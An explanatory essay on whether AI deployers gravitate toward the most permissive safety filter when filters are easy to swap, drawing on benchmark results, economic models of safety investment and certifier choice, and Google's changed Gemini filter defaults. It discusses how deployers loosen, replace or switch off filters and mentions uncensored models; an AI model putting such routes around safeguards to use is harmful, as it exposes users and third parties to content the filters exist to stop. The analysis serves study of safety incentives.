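# Do deployers choose the most permissive safety filter when filters are interchangeable?

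## What a safety filter does and how a deployer chooses one

A safety filter, which engineers often call a guardrail, is software that screens the requests people send to an AI system, or the answers the system gives, and blocks those it scores as harmful. It is separate from the AI model that writes the answers. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, supplies the model. The deployer is the company or agency that puts the model into a product, such as a homework helper or a bank's chat assistant, and in many cases it also picks the filter.

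When a safety filter blocks a harmless request, the deployer loses business, but when it lets a harmful answer through, much of the damage may fall on someone else. This suggests that if switching filters takes almost no money or effort, deployers will drift towards the most permissive filter, the one that blocks least at the same task. People have made the same prediction about older markets where the party being inspected chooses its inspector, such as exhaust tests and credit ratings. Whether it holds for AI depends first on what a filter does and what a deployer gains by loosening it.

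### Scores, thresholds and two errors

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a filter by a risk score S and a threshold τ (tau). The filter passes text if S is at or below τ, and otherwise returns nothing to the user. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 passes a request that scores 0.7, but lowering the threshold to 0.6 blocks the same request.

Some filters return a label instead of a number. For example, some deployers ask a large general-purpose model to either accept or reject a text. Qwen3Guard, a widely used open filter, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The deployer decides whether "controversial" counts as harmful, which has the same effect as setting a threshold.

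A safety filter can check requests before they reach the model or check what the model produces. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an input filter stops a bad request early, which saves the cost of running the main model, while an output filter catches harmful images or text produced in response to an innocent-looking request. Some products have both filters, and some have only one.

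A filter can make two errors: it can stop a harmless request or answer (a false block) or let a harmful one through (missed harm). For any single filter, lowering the threshold reduces missed harm but increases false blocks. The difficult cases are near the boundary between harmless and harmful, because nurses, crime reporters and network defenders have legitimate reasons to use the vocabulary of overdoses, weapons and malware.

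A deployer can use a single filter that is strict about some categories of harm, such as weapons, and permissive about others, such as insults. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter whose developers set a separate threshold for each category, so that it catches as much as possible in high-risk categories and is more permissive on topics where most of the traffic is legitimate.

### What a deployer can change

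A deployer who finds a filter too strict can loosen its threshold, replace it, or switch it off. Loosening the threshold reduces the amount of harmless content the filter blocks but increases the amount of harmful content it misses. Another filter will have been trained differently and will often define harm differently, so both error rates may change at once. Switching the filter off stops it from blocking harmless content, but also from catching anything harmful.

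Most models still have some defence when the filter is switched off, because providers train them to refuse harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests to the open model Gemma-4-31B eight times each, with no filter. The model gave a complying answer to only 60 of them, about 9%. Every filter in the study also caught a larger share of the requests the model refuses than of the requests it answers. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests on a benchmark therefore prevents less harm than that figure suggests, because the model would have refused many of those requests anyway.

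To remove the refusals as well, a deployer has to change the model. Uncensored models are easy to find. Leonhard Waibl and two colleagues used an uncensored variant of an open model from the French company Mistral to generate harmful text for the benchmark described below.

### Swapping one filter for another

Filters are interchangeable when a deployer can replace one with another without spending much money or time or changing much code. Until recently, most filters were not interchangeable. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reported from a meeting of more than 45 specialists that safety tools often did not work together, which added to developers' time and costs. This mainly affected developers who used open models, because most closed models offered over the internet have some filtering built in.

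Every swap meant rewriting the code around the filter, because each filter takes input in its own format and returns its verdict in its own vocabulary. Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by the makers of the Firefox browser, removed most of that work with a free software library. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that the library prepares the text and reads the verdict for every filter it supports. A programmer creates a filter with one line of code that contains the filter's name, such as `GuardrailName.DEEPSET`, and passes text to it with a second line. The verdict comes back in the same form whichever filter is running. To try another filter, the programmer changes the name and supplies any settings the new filter requires.

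Mozilla.ai advertises switching between filter suppliers "without changing your code" on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The sample program there sends a request to the model only if it passes the filter. The product page, *any guardrail*, has the slogan "Choose your version of safety". A filter's threshold can be just as easy to set. 0DIN's *any-guardrail Integration* shows an example where the threshold is a setting in the line of code that creates the filter.

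A few filters still require the user to open an account with the model-sharing site Hugging Face and request permission to download, according to the library's *Quick Start* guide. Filters that share an interface are also not necessarily equivalent, because their lists of harms may not match each other or the deployer's product. Mozilla.ai presents the library as a way to test which filter works best for a given use, which is a good reason to want one. A deployer could use the same two lines of code to look for the filter that rejects content least often, but the ease of that search is not evidence that anyone is doing it.

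### How far the available filters differ

Easy swapping matters because filters differ widely in what they block. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison so far, covering 33 systems from 17 developers, none of whom employed the testers. It tested 24 of the systems on input filtering, using 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The systems caught between 18.3% and 94.9% of the harmful requests. Nineteen blocked fewer than 1% of the harmless requests, but one blocked 20.3%.

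| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Delay per request | Price of 1,400 requests, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.18 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| GPT-5.2, instructed to act as a filter | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.69 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | free |
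| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.07 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.03 |

Changing a setting within one filter also matters. Qwen3Guard 8B catches 94.9% of harmful content when "controversial" counts as harmful and 82.3% when it does not, so the share it misses more than triples, from 5.1% to 17.7%.

The filter in the top row of the table caught almost every harmful request, blocked no harmless ones and answered in a fifth of a second. This is probably only weak evidence against the prediction that deployers will loosen their filters, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, and a strict filter blocks few harmless requests when the requests are clear-cut. The test also included only 300 harmless requests. A filter that blocked none of them could still have a true rate of false blocks as high as 1.3%, or about 13,000 per million harmless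 requests.

Other tests give much higher rates. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip, also compares filters on 72,229 items from public benchmarks. In that comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless content, while the paper's own filter flagged 9.8%. Waibl and colleagues had measured gpt-oss-safeguard at 0.0% and the smallest Qwen3Guard at 0.7%. *PGuard* (2026) reports results on harmless real-world queries, which are closer to daily use. Versions of the PGuard filter stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of them on average, and both Qwen3Guard models in the comparison stopped more.

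The share of harm that filters miss varies just as much. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on requests written from the safety rules in 17 regional regulatory documents, in 13 language settings. On the basic requests, existing filters caught from 1% to 94% of the violations and blocked from 0% to 46% of the harmless requests. Omni-moderation had the lowest catch rate, 1%, though it caught 74.1% in the test by Waibl and colleagues. The filter that caught 94%, gpt-oss-safeguard, had an advantage because it received the relevant rule along with each request.

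A filter that is permissive in one language can be strict in another. The smaller HaloGuard model blocks 4.3% of harmless requests in English and 68.5% in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Tamil. A deployer serving Tamil speakers could therefore look for a more permissive filter without being careless about safety.

Some of what a benchmark records as permissiveness also reflects a defensible disagreement about what counts as harmful. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and attributed 731 to mistakes in the benchmarks, including a request for a joke about men that was labeled "harmful". They were judging their own filter by their own rules, so the count may be too high, but the joke is a fair example.

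Filters vary widely in strictness, but no filter has a single level of strictness that a deployer could look up. How tempted a deployer is to loosen its filter depends on how much of its own traffic falls near the line between allowed and blocked content.

### One choice worked through

Suppose a deployer handles 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are harmful and 998,000 are harmless. The strict filter blocks 5% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. The permissive filter blocks 1% and misses 40%. Each false block costs the deployer $0.05 in lost business. Each harmful request that gets past the filter does $20 of damage on average, including those that do no damage because the model refuses them. All these figures are invented. The error rates are plausible given the benchmarks above, but the dollar amounts are only meant to make the arithmetic concrete.

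The strict filter makes 49,900 false blocks and the permissive one makes 9,980. At five cents per false block, the difference of 39,920 is worth $1,996 to the deployer. But the permissive filter lets through 800 harmful requests, 600 more than the strict one. The permissive filter is therefore the better financial choice if each additional harmful request costs the deployer less than about $3.33 ($1,996 / 600).

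What the deployer pays per harmful request is the full damage multiplied by the share of harm borne, meaning the part that comes back to the deployer through liability, lost custom or penalties. In general:

break-even share = (cost of a false block × false blocks avoided) ÷ (full damage × additional harmful requests let through)

Here the threshold is 1,996 ÷ 12,000, or about 17%. A deployer who bears less than 17% of the damage prefers the permissive filter, even though it saves only $1,996 and adds $12,000 of damage.

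There is a third option, which is no filter at all.

| | Strict filter | Permissive filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 49,900 | 9,980 | 0 |
| Harmful requests let through | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Cost to the deployer, bearing 25% of the damage | $3,495 | $4,499 | $10,000 |
| Cost to the deployer, bearing 10% | $2,895 | $2,099 | $4,000 |
| Cost to the deployer, bearing 1% | $2,535 | $659 | $400 |
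| Cost to everyone together | $6,495 | $16,499 | $40,000 |

A deployer that bears 25% of the harm keeps the strict filter, one that bears 10% chooses the permissive filter, and one that bears 1% switches the filter off. The change from the permissive filter to no filter comes at roughly 2%. The claim that "deployers will choose the most permissive option" therefore requires their share of the harm to be close to zero. If the share is small but not close to zero, they loosen the filter but keep it on.

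The permissive filter can also be the right choice. If only 0.02% of requests are harmful, as might be true of a recipe app, and nothing else changes, the permissive filter still saves about $2,000. It lets through only 60 more harmful requests, which do $1,200 of damage. A deployer who paid for all of the harm would still choose it. We can therefore conclude little from a deployer's use of a permissive filter without knowing what its customers ask for.

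Artificial Analysis produced its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also supplies filters. It gives deployers much the same advice: "Lean toward whichever error is cheaper for your product." It suggests permissive filters for social platforms, consumer chat and creative tools, and strict ones for clinical tools and child safety. This is sound business advice, but it is based only on the deployer's costs and leaves out the 83% or more of the damage that falls on other people in the example above.

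Price and delay are further reasons to choose one filter over another. Artificial Analysis calls a filter "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost but no feature that a user asked for. An output filter can be especially annoying because the product may have to hold back text until the check is done. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, screening a million requests one at a time costs about $490 with GPT-5.2 and about $130 with Qwen3Guard 8B. If the permissive filter in the example were also $360 cheaper to run, the break-even share would rise from 17% to about 20%.

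That shift is modest, and it need not favour permissive filters. Price and delay push deployers away from slow filters, which are not always the strict ones. ShieldGemma is the fastest filter in the table and catches the least, but Qwen3Guard in its strict mode is faster than omni-moderation and Llama Guard 4 and catches far more than either. Deployers can avoid all of the price and delay only by switching the filter off.

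### Four names for the problem

In the worked example, the filters stay the same and only the deployer's choice changes. Several versions of the problem have occurred in other markets, and four terms distinguish them.

Forum shopping means choosing whichever of several authorised reviewers is expected to be most favourable, as when a researcher submits a study to a second ethics board after the first rejects it. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs to come under laxer rules or a laxer supervisor, as when a bank changes its type of licence to get a more lenient regulator. In a race to the bottom, competing suppliers or authorities lower their standards to win or keep customers. For example, garages that test exhausts might pass a growing number of dirty cars because drivers avoid garages that fail them. Catering means that a single reviewer softens its judgement to keep a client,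 as when a rating agency gives a bond a better grade so that the issuer doesn't go to a competitor.

Forum shopping and catering are easy to confuse because both give the client a lenient verdict. A deployer who tries ten filters through any-guardrail and keeps the loosest is forum shopping. The filters have not changed, so a deployer who wants a strict one can still get it. A filter company that loosens its default thresholds because a large customer complained about false blocks is catering, and every other customer who relies on the defaults gets the looser filter too. Catering can happen even if no customer switches, as long as the company believes that the customer could leave. That is easy to believe when a library lets customers switch by naming a different filter.

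## What economic models predict about competition and safety

The break-even example had one deployer with no rivals, and the model it bought was fixed. Real deployers compete for customers, and the providers who sell them models decide how much to spend on safety. Economic models of these markets differ on whether competition makes products safer, largely because they rest on different assumptions about who pays for accidents and what buyers can see.

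### Competition among deployers who pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing deployers. The deployers might be travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can train the chatbot further on its own data to prevent this, or pay the provider for a safer model. The game has four stages:

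1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Each company makes its choice knowing how the others will respond at later stages. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the number of useful safety training examples behind the product. The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. It covers ordinary production and the accidents that no amount of training prevents. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents. A large b means that poor training is expensive, and β sets how fast the avoidable cost falls as n grows. Halving that cost takes twice as much data if β is 1 and four times as much if β is 0.5.

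Both the provider's examples and the deployer's count towards n, though the provider's count for less because they fit the deployer's task less closely. A deployer keeps adding examples until the next one costs more than it saves, which gives a target of

n* = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of an example and A measures how sharply the deployer's profit falls when its unit cost rises. If the provider has already supplied part of the target, the deployer buys only the rest.

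Competition affects safety investment through A. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from rivals. The deployer counts those sales as a gain, but they add nothing to the industry's total. Deployers therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, A is its joint-profit value multiplied by (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ), where m is the number of deployers and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five deployers and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If β is 1, each deployer aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise joint profit.

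Industry profit is a low benchmark because it ignores customers. Tsoy also uses a benchmark he calls market welfare, which adds the benefit customers get from their purchases. Competing deployers invest more than this benchmark only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. Two deployers can never meet the condition, while five meet it once γ passes about 0.6. Even market welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to customers.

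More competitors can also mean less safety in absolute terms. Each deployer has a smaller share of the market, so it spreads the cost of training over fewer units. With γ at 0.5 and β at 1, going from two deployers to ten cuts each deployer's safety target by about a third. The provider, however, has more incentive to invest in safety because it can sell the same work to more customers. In Tsoy's model, total safety investment can fall as the first few competitors enter the market, but it rises when there are many.

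The provider in this model pays nothing for accidents, but it has a reason to invest in safety because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates, however. Suppose deployers pay by subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power, and its contribution to n is the square root of the number of examples it collects. It then collects a quarter as many examples as would maximize industry profit. As long as deployers still add their own training, they make up the shortfall, so the product is just as safe but costs the industry more. The product can be less safe if the provider does all the training.

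### What changes when a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests

Tsoy writes about training data, but a deployer who pays for a better filter faces a similar choice. How far the results apply to filters depends mainly on three assumptions.

The first is that deployers bear the damage from accidents, through lost reputation or fines. If b consists entirely of accident damage and β is 1, a deployer who bears 10% of the damage aims for about 32% as much safety training as one who bears all of it. A deployer who bears 1% aims for 10% as much. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. Splitting the existing liability between provider and deployer doesn't affect safety, because the provider recovers its part through a higher fee. Adding new liability usually raises investment, unless training can't prevent most of the accidents.

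Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The formula treats accidents as a steady cost that grows with use. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to spend extra on preventing a disaster whose damages would be several times its assets. The model gives no reason to think competition would make deployers careful about such disasters.

For filters, the most important assumption is that safety investment never makes the product less useful. Tsoy reasons that a deployer already wants some balance between safety and usefulness, and more data only helps it get closer to that balance. The assumption is reasonable when a deployer moves to a filter with both fewer misses and fewer false blocks, such as from omni-moderation to Qwen3Guard's strict mode in the test by Waibl and colleagues. It fails when a deployer lowers a filter's threshold, because that adds false blocks.

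It is simple to add false blocks to the formula. Let n now stand for strictness, and suppose each unit of strictness costs the deployer f in lost business per unit of output:

c = a + b / n^β + fn

The deployer's target becomes (βbA / (λ + fA))^(1/(1+β)). The table uses the invented values b = 4, β = 1 and λ = 1.

| Sensitivity of profit to cost (A) | Target if strictness causes no false blocks | Target if false blocks cost f = 1 |
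|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 2.0 |

When filters make no false blocks, the strictness a deployer chooses keeps rising as its profit becomes more sensitive to cost. False blocks cap that strictness at 2, where slightly more would lose as much in business as it saved in accidents.

If changing the filter costs nothing, λ is zero and the target is exactly 2 for any value of A. A deployer who can edit a threshold or type in the name of another filter is close to this case. Competition then no longer affects safety through Tsoy's channel, and the choice depends only on b and f, as in the break-even example.

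Competition can still change b and f. A false block costs the deployer more if the annoyed user can switch to a rival, and an accident costs more if customers leave over it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the product. Users of a general chat app run into false blocks themselves, while the harm a filter misses often falls on someone else, so competition there seems likely to favour permissive filters. A school that buys a homework helper may tolerate some false blocks but cancel the contract after one bad incident.

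Easy switching may also weaken the incentive to build better filters. When Tsoy extends the model to several providers, he has to assume that switching between them is costly. Otherwise, the providers undercut each other until none earns anything from its customers, and they leave the market. Companies that sell interchangeable filters could face the same problem, although some companies, such as OpenAI, give filters away to support another part of their business.

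### How a weak safety floor can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that setting a legal minimum for safety in response to permissive deployers can make products less safe if the minimum is low and applies only to deployers.

In the simplest version of the game, a provider brings a product to some level of safety, and a deployer then makes it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

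Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split it evenly. Without regulation, the provider contributes 0.25 and the deployer adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires deployers to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the 0.50 they already reach. Safety falls to 0.49, because the provider can now contribute nothing, knowing that the deployer must meet the requirement alone or leave the market. The deployer spends 0.2401 to reach 0.49 and receives 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of about 0.005. The provider receives 0.245 and spends nothing.

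A lower floor can reduce safety more. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to the level of the floor, so a floor of 0.38 cuts it by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, it has no effect because the provider earns more by investing as it did before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor reduces safety in every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue. When they let the companies renegotiate the split under the 0.49 floor, the provider gets about 88% of the revenue and the deployer makes no profit.

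Regulating both companies avoids the problem. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. The companies could agree to these levels privately, but each would then gain by cutting its own contribution. Regulation makes the agreement binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

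In Tsoy's model, weak floors never backfire. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' model to its stylised costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest that the difference comes more specifically from how deployers respond when the provider does less on safety. In the game above, the deployer adds the same 0.25 regardless of what the provider supplies, so a provider that does less has a less safe product and earns less revenue. The floor removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers have a target for total safety and make up the shortfall even without a floor, so a floor below their target gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. A floor above the target raises safety, though a very strict one may lead deployers to give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market.

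For filters, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the deployer adds the filter. If the law requires every deployer to have a filter, a provider may train its model less carefully. This could matter a great deal, since the model's own refusals stopped most of the harmful requests in Karne's test. But the requirement can backfire only if deployers already do more than the law would require, so a legal minimum can't make a product less safe if it has no safeguards to begin with.

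### Choosing a strict certifier to win over buyers

In Tsoy's model, deployers care about safety because accidents cost them money. A company might also choose a strict check to convince buyers that its product is good. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies sellers who choose their own certifier. A strict certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval is more persuasive.

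Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model briefly. A buyer's benefit from the product is

U = a + b + c

These letters have different meanings from those in Tsoy's formula. Here a is the product's known strength, b is its quality, which neither the seller nor the buyers know, and c is whatever the seller concedes to buyers, such as a lower price. The seller picks a certifier and a concession, and the certifier then learns b and decides whether to approve.

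Certifiers differ in how much weight, α, they give to the seller's profit, π. A certifier approves a product if U + απ is at least zero, where U is the benefit to buyers. A certifier with α = 0 approves only products that benefit buyers, while one with a high α also approves some that don't. Buyers know this, so they estimate the average quality of approved products based on who approved them.

Suppose two companies sell tutoring bots to schools. Each bot's hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The first bot is known to teach well, so schools will buy it if they expect its hidden quality to be at least 60. The second teaches less well, so they need to expect at least 80. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each certifier has a fixed pass mark.

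| Certifier's pass mark | Chance of passing | Average quality of bots that pass | Chance of selling the stronger bot | Chance of selling the weaker bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 80% | 60 | 80% | 0% |
| 60 | 40% | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| 80 | 20% | 90 | 20% | 20% |

The stronger bot's maker does best with the certifier whose pass mark is 20. The weaker bot would probably pass that test too, but the result wouldn't persuade any school to buy it, so its maker needs the certifier whose pass mark is 60. Neither company gains from using the strictest certifier.

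The weaker bot's maker could also lower its price. If schools would then accept an expected quality of 70, the pass mark could be 40, which would raise the chance of a sale from 40% to 60%. The price cut is worthwhile if the company keeps more than two-thirds of its profit on each sale. The general result is that sellers of weaker products choose stricter certifiers and make larger concessions.

All of this depends on schools knowing who certified the bot. If they saw only the word "certified", both companies would choose the pass mark of 0. Schools that understood this would expect an average quality of 50 and buy neither bot, while schools that trusted the label would buy both.

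Some evidence suggests that the model describes real behaviour. Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting organisations, where technology companies agree on common designs. A company that wants its patented technology in a standard can choose among these organisations, some of which require concessions such as licensing the patents free of charge. Organisations that were friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions, as the model predicts, and the pattern was stronger in fields with many competing organisations. This is a correlation, and the sample, which the researchers built from referrals and published lists, includes only organisations that had survived. The study also concerns patents, so it is at best indirect evidence about safety.

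Later models suggest that outcomes other than the middle course in the table are possible. In Gill and Sgroi's *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, a seller who knows how good the product is and can set the price after seeing the test result chooses either the toughest or the softest test available, depending on how precise the buyers' own information is.

Sellers may also hide a failure. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) analyse sellers who apply to a demanding certifier first and, if rejected, go to a more lenient one without telling buyers. Buyers then suspect that any product with a lenient certificate has failed elsewhere. That suspicion gives other sellers a reason to try the demanding certifier first, which makes the suspicion more accurate. Forcing certifiers to publish rejections would help sellers as a group but leave buyers less informed about quality,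 probably because sellers would be more reluctant to risk a public failure.

A filter can work like a certificate if the deployer tells customers which one it uses and they know how strict it is. But people who use a chatbot usually can't see which filter it uses, and some would prefer a permissive one. The buyers in Lerner and Tirole's model want quality because they suffer if it is poor. When a permissive filter harms other people instead, even well-informed buyers may not reward a strict one.

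### Predictions for the cases

The reasoning in Tsoy and in Lerner and Tirole suggests that garages will be lenient in exhaust tests. The driver pays for a failed test, while the fumes mostly harm other people, who have no say in which garage the driver uses. A strict test would spare the driver almost no accident losses, which is the benefit Tsoy considers, and there is no buyer for it to reassure, which is the benefit Lerner and Tirole consider.

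Credit ratings should turn out better, since investors lose money on a bond that an agency has rated too generously, and they can see which agency rated it. Issuers of doubtful bonds should then prefer a strict agency. If they choose lenient ones instead, investors probably either can't tell which agencies are strict or have a reason not to care, such as a rule that accepts any agency's rating. Similarly, a bank might choose a strict supervisor to reassure depositors, but it has less reason to do so if the government guarantees their deposits.

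The models predict the strictest filters where customers are harmed by what the filter misses and can trace that harm to the deployer. Toys meet the first condition, because parents care about what a toy says to their child. But parents can't inspect the filter in the shop, so a toy maker may have little reason to be careful until an incident becomes public. The prediction is clearer when a military customer pays for a product with fewer restrictions. Much of the harm from a mistake could fall on people outside the contract, so the models predict that suppliers competing for the business will loosen or remove the filter.

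## Developer platforms that let customers set the filter

A deployer who rents a model usually reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Some providers run filters on this interface and let the deployer adjust them, often with a single line of code. If deployers prefer permissive filters, these platforms should be among the first places where that preference is visible. But the provider decides which settings exist, which one is the default and who needs permission to change it, so a deployer with a loose filter may not have chosen it.

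### Gemini's adjustable filters

Google sells access to its Gemini models through the Gemini API. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories that a deployer can filter: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety filters. The filter rates the probability that a text is harmful as negligible, low, medium or high. For each category, the deployer chooses how high the rating must be before the filter blocks the text.

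| Setting | What the filter blocks | Models that have it as the default |
|---|---|---|
| Block most | Low, medium or high probability of harm | |
| Block some | Medium or high probability | Models released before late September 2024 |
| Block few | High probability | |
| Block none | Nothing, but the deployer still receives the ratings | Later Gemini 1.5 models and Gemini 2.0 |
| Off | Nothing, and the deployer receives no ratings | Gemini 2.5 and later |

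The Gemini API rates text by how likely it is to be harmful, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse violence. A deployer who chooses "Block few" may therefore let through severe content that received a lower rating.

The same setting can be stricter on Google's cloud platform. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filter there by default scores severity as well as probability and blocks a text if either score reaches the threshold.

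In July 2024, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm unless the deployer changed the setting. On 24 September 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced two updated Gemini 1.5 models on which no adjustable filter would run unless the developer applied one. Google's later documentation, in a copy hosted by the software company Apidog, lists the default for those models and newer stable ones as "Block none". With Gemini 2.5 the default became "Off". The important change was the one in September 2024, when Google stopped applying the adjustable filters by default, because the later move to "Off" only removed the safety ratings.

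A deployer who never opened the settings went from a moderately strict filter to none by moving to a newer model. In 2024, Google told deployers that the default suited most uses and that they should change it only if their product consistently required it. Google now gives nearly the same advice about a default of "Off", so following it leaves a deployer without a filter.

Some deployers may not know that the filter is off. Google Cloud's guide lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a list of settings further down the same page still labels "Block some" as the default. A programmer who read only that list could launch a product believing the filter was on. The actual default is the same for all developers who build on Gemini, including toy makers.

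### What stays on when the filter is off

*Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide from Firebase, Google's service for app developers, describes built-in protections that deployers can't change or disable. These apply to every request and answer and guard against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Separate fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers.

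Even the most permissive filter a Gemini deployer can choose therefore leaves considerable protection in place. But a deployer who leaves the filter off for harassment, hate speech and ordinary sexual content depends on the model's training and any filter the deployer adds.

Google also has an approval rule, but it doesn't limit who can go without the filter. On Google Cloud, "Block none" is restricted to some customers, while "Off" is open to everyone. Both let through all content in the adjustable categories, but only "Block none" lets developers see Google's ratings. Firebase recommends "Block none" to developers who run their own moderation, because they can use the ratings to decide what to block. On Google Cloud, these developers may need permission, even though developers who want no moderation don't. The restriction is probably left over from a time when "Block none" was the loosest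 setting available.

### Reasons for the change of default

Google has given two reasons for leaving the filters off. In 2024, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick wrote that developers could then decide which configuration suited their product. Google's current guide instead refers to "the model's inherent safety", meaning that the model itself behaves well enough for most uses.

The second reason is plausible. If Gemini refuses most harmful requests by itself, as the model in Karne's test did, turning the filter off adds little harm. But the September 2024 models refused less than their predecessors. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick presented this as an improvement in helpfulness and added that Google was still upholding its content policies. They gave no figures for how often the new models produced harmful answers with the filters on and with them off, which would show how much harm turning them off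 adds.

Google also listed the new filter defaults at the top of the announcement, next to higher usage limits and a price cut of more than 50%. It evidently expected developers to like the change, and some did. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it "a welcome change" on his blog. One participant in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?*, thought it would help people who didn't want to pay thousands or submit exception requests "simply to get around a poor moderator".

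That comment is one of the few direct signs of what deployers wanted. It suggests that some developers had been looking for a way around the filter and that not all of them had found it easy to loosen. But the complaint is about a poor filter, and a developer who thinks a filter makes too many mistakes may be happy with a more accurate one.

At least one developer had the opposite complaint. On Google Cloud's forum, ChrisMICDUP described sending the same message, with two obscenities and a threat to kill, to the old and new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The old version stopped and rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content. With the same code, the new version rated it low or negligible in every category. A forum reply attributed this to changes in the underlying filter, which Google may update whenever it releases a new model.

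This is one message from one developer, but it points to a problem with measuring permissiveness from settings. A deployer that keeps its threshold at "Block some" can still end up with a looser filter if the provider changes what counts as medium, and the deployer may want its old filter back.

### How many deployers change the settings

Google's guides explain how to change the settings but don't include the number of deployers who do. Google could probably count them, since deployers send their safety settings with their API requests.

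Figures from before September 2024 would be the most informative. Deployers then had to loosen the filter deliberately, so the share who did would be some evidence of their preferences. Today deployers have to turn the filter on, and those without one may just not have thought about it.

In a made-up example, 70 of 100 deployers keep whatever default they are given, 20 want the filter off and 10 want it on. If the default is "Block some", 80 of them run the filter, but if it is "Off", only 10 do, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

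Even a low count today could have an innocent explanation, because Google sees only its own filter. A deployer may have turned it off, or left it off, because it runs Qwen3Guard or a filter built for its own product. Running two filters means getting false blocks from both, so a deployer with a good filter of its own has a reason not to use Google's.

Some deployers also let their users choose the filter settings. TypingMind's *Safety settings for Gemini models* announced that users of the chat app could adjust Gemini's filter categories in the app's model settings. A count of requests with loose settings would therefore include settings that users chose with the deployer's permission.

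### The same model on a website and through an API

Google and OpenAI also deploy their models in their own chat products. If they are stricter there than on their APIs, it may be because they expect more of the blame for a bad answer in a product that carries their name.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, looked for such a difference. They wrote 100 sensitive statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as violence and drugs. Some were plainly hostile or dangerous, while others were ordinary questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. In October 2025 they submitted every statement to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the public website, and collected 400 responses. They preceded each statement with the same instruction. They did not change the API's safety settings, so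 Gemini's adjustable filters would have been off, given Google's documented default.

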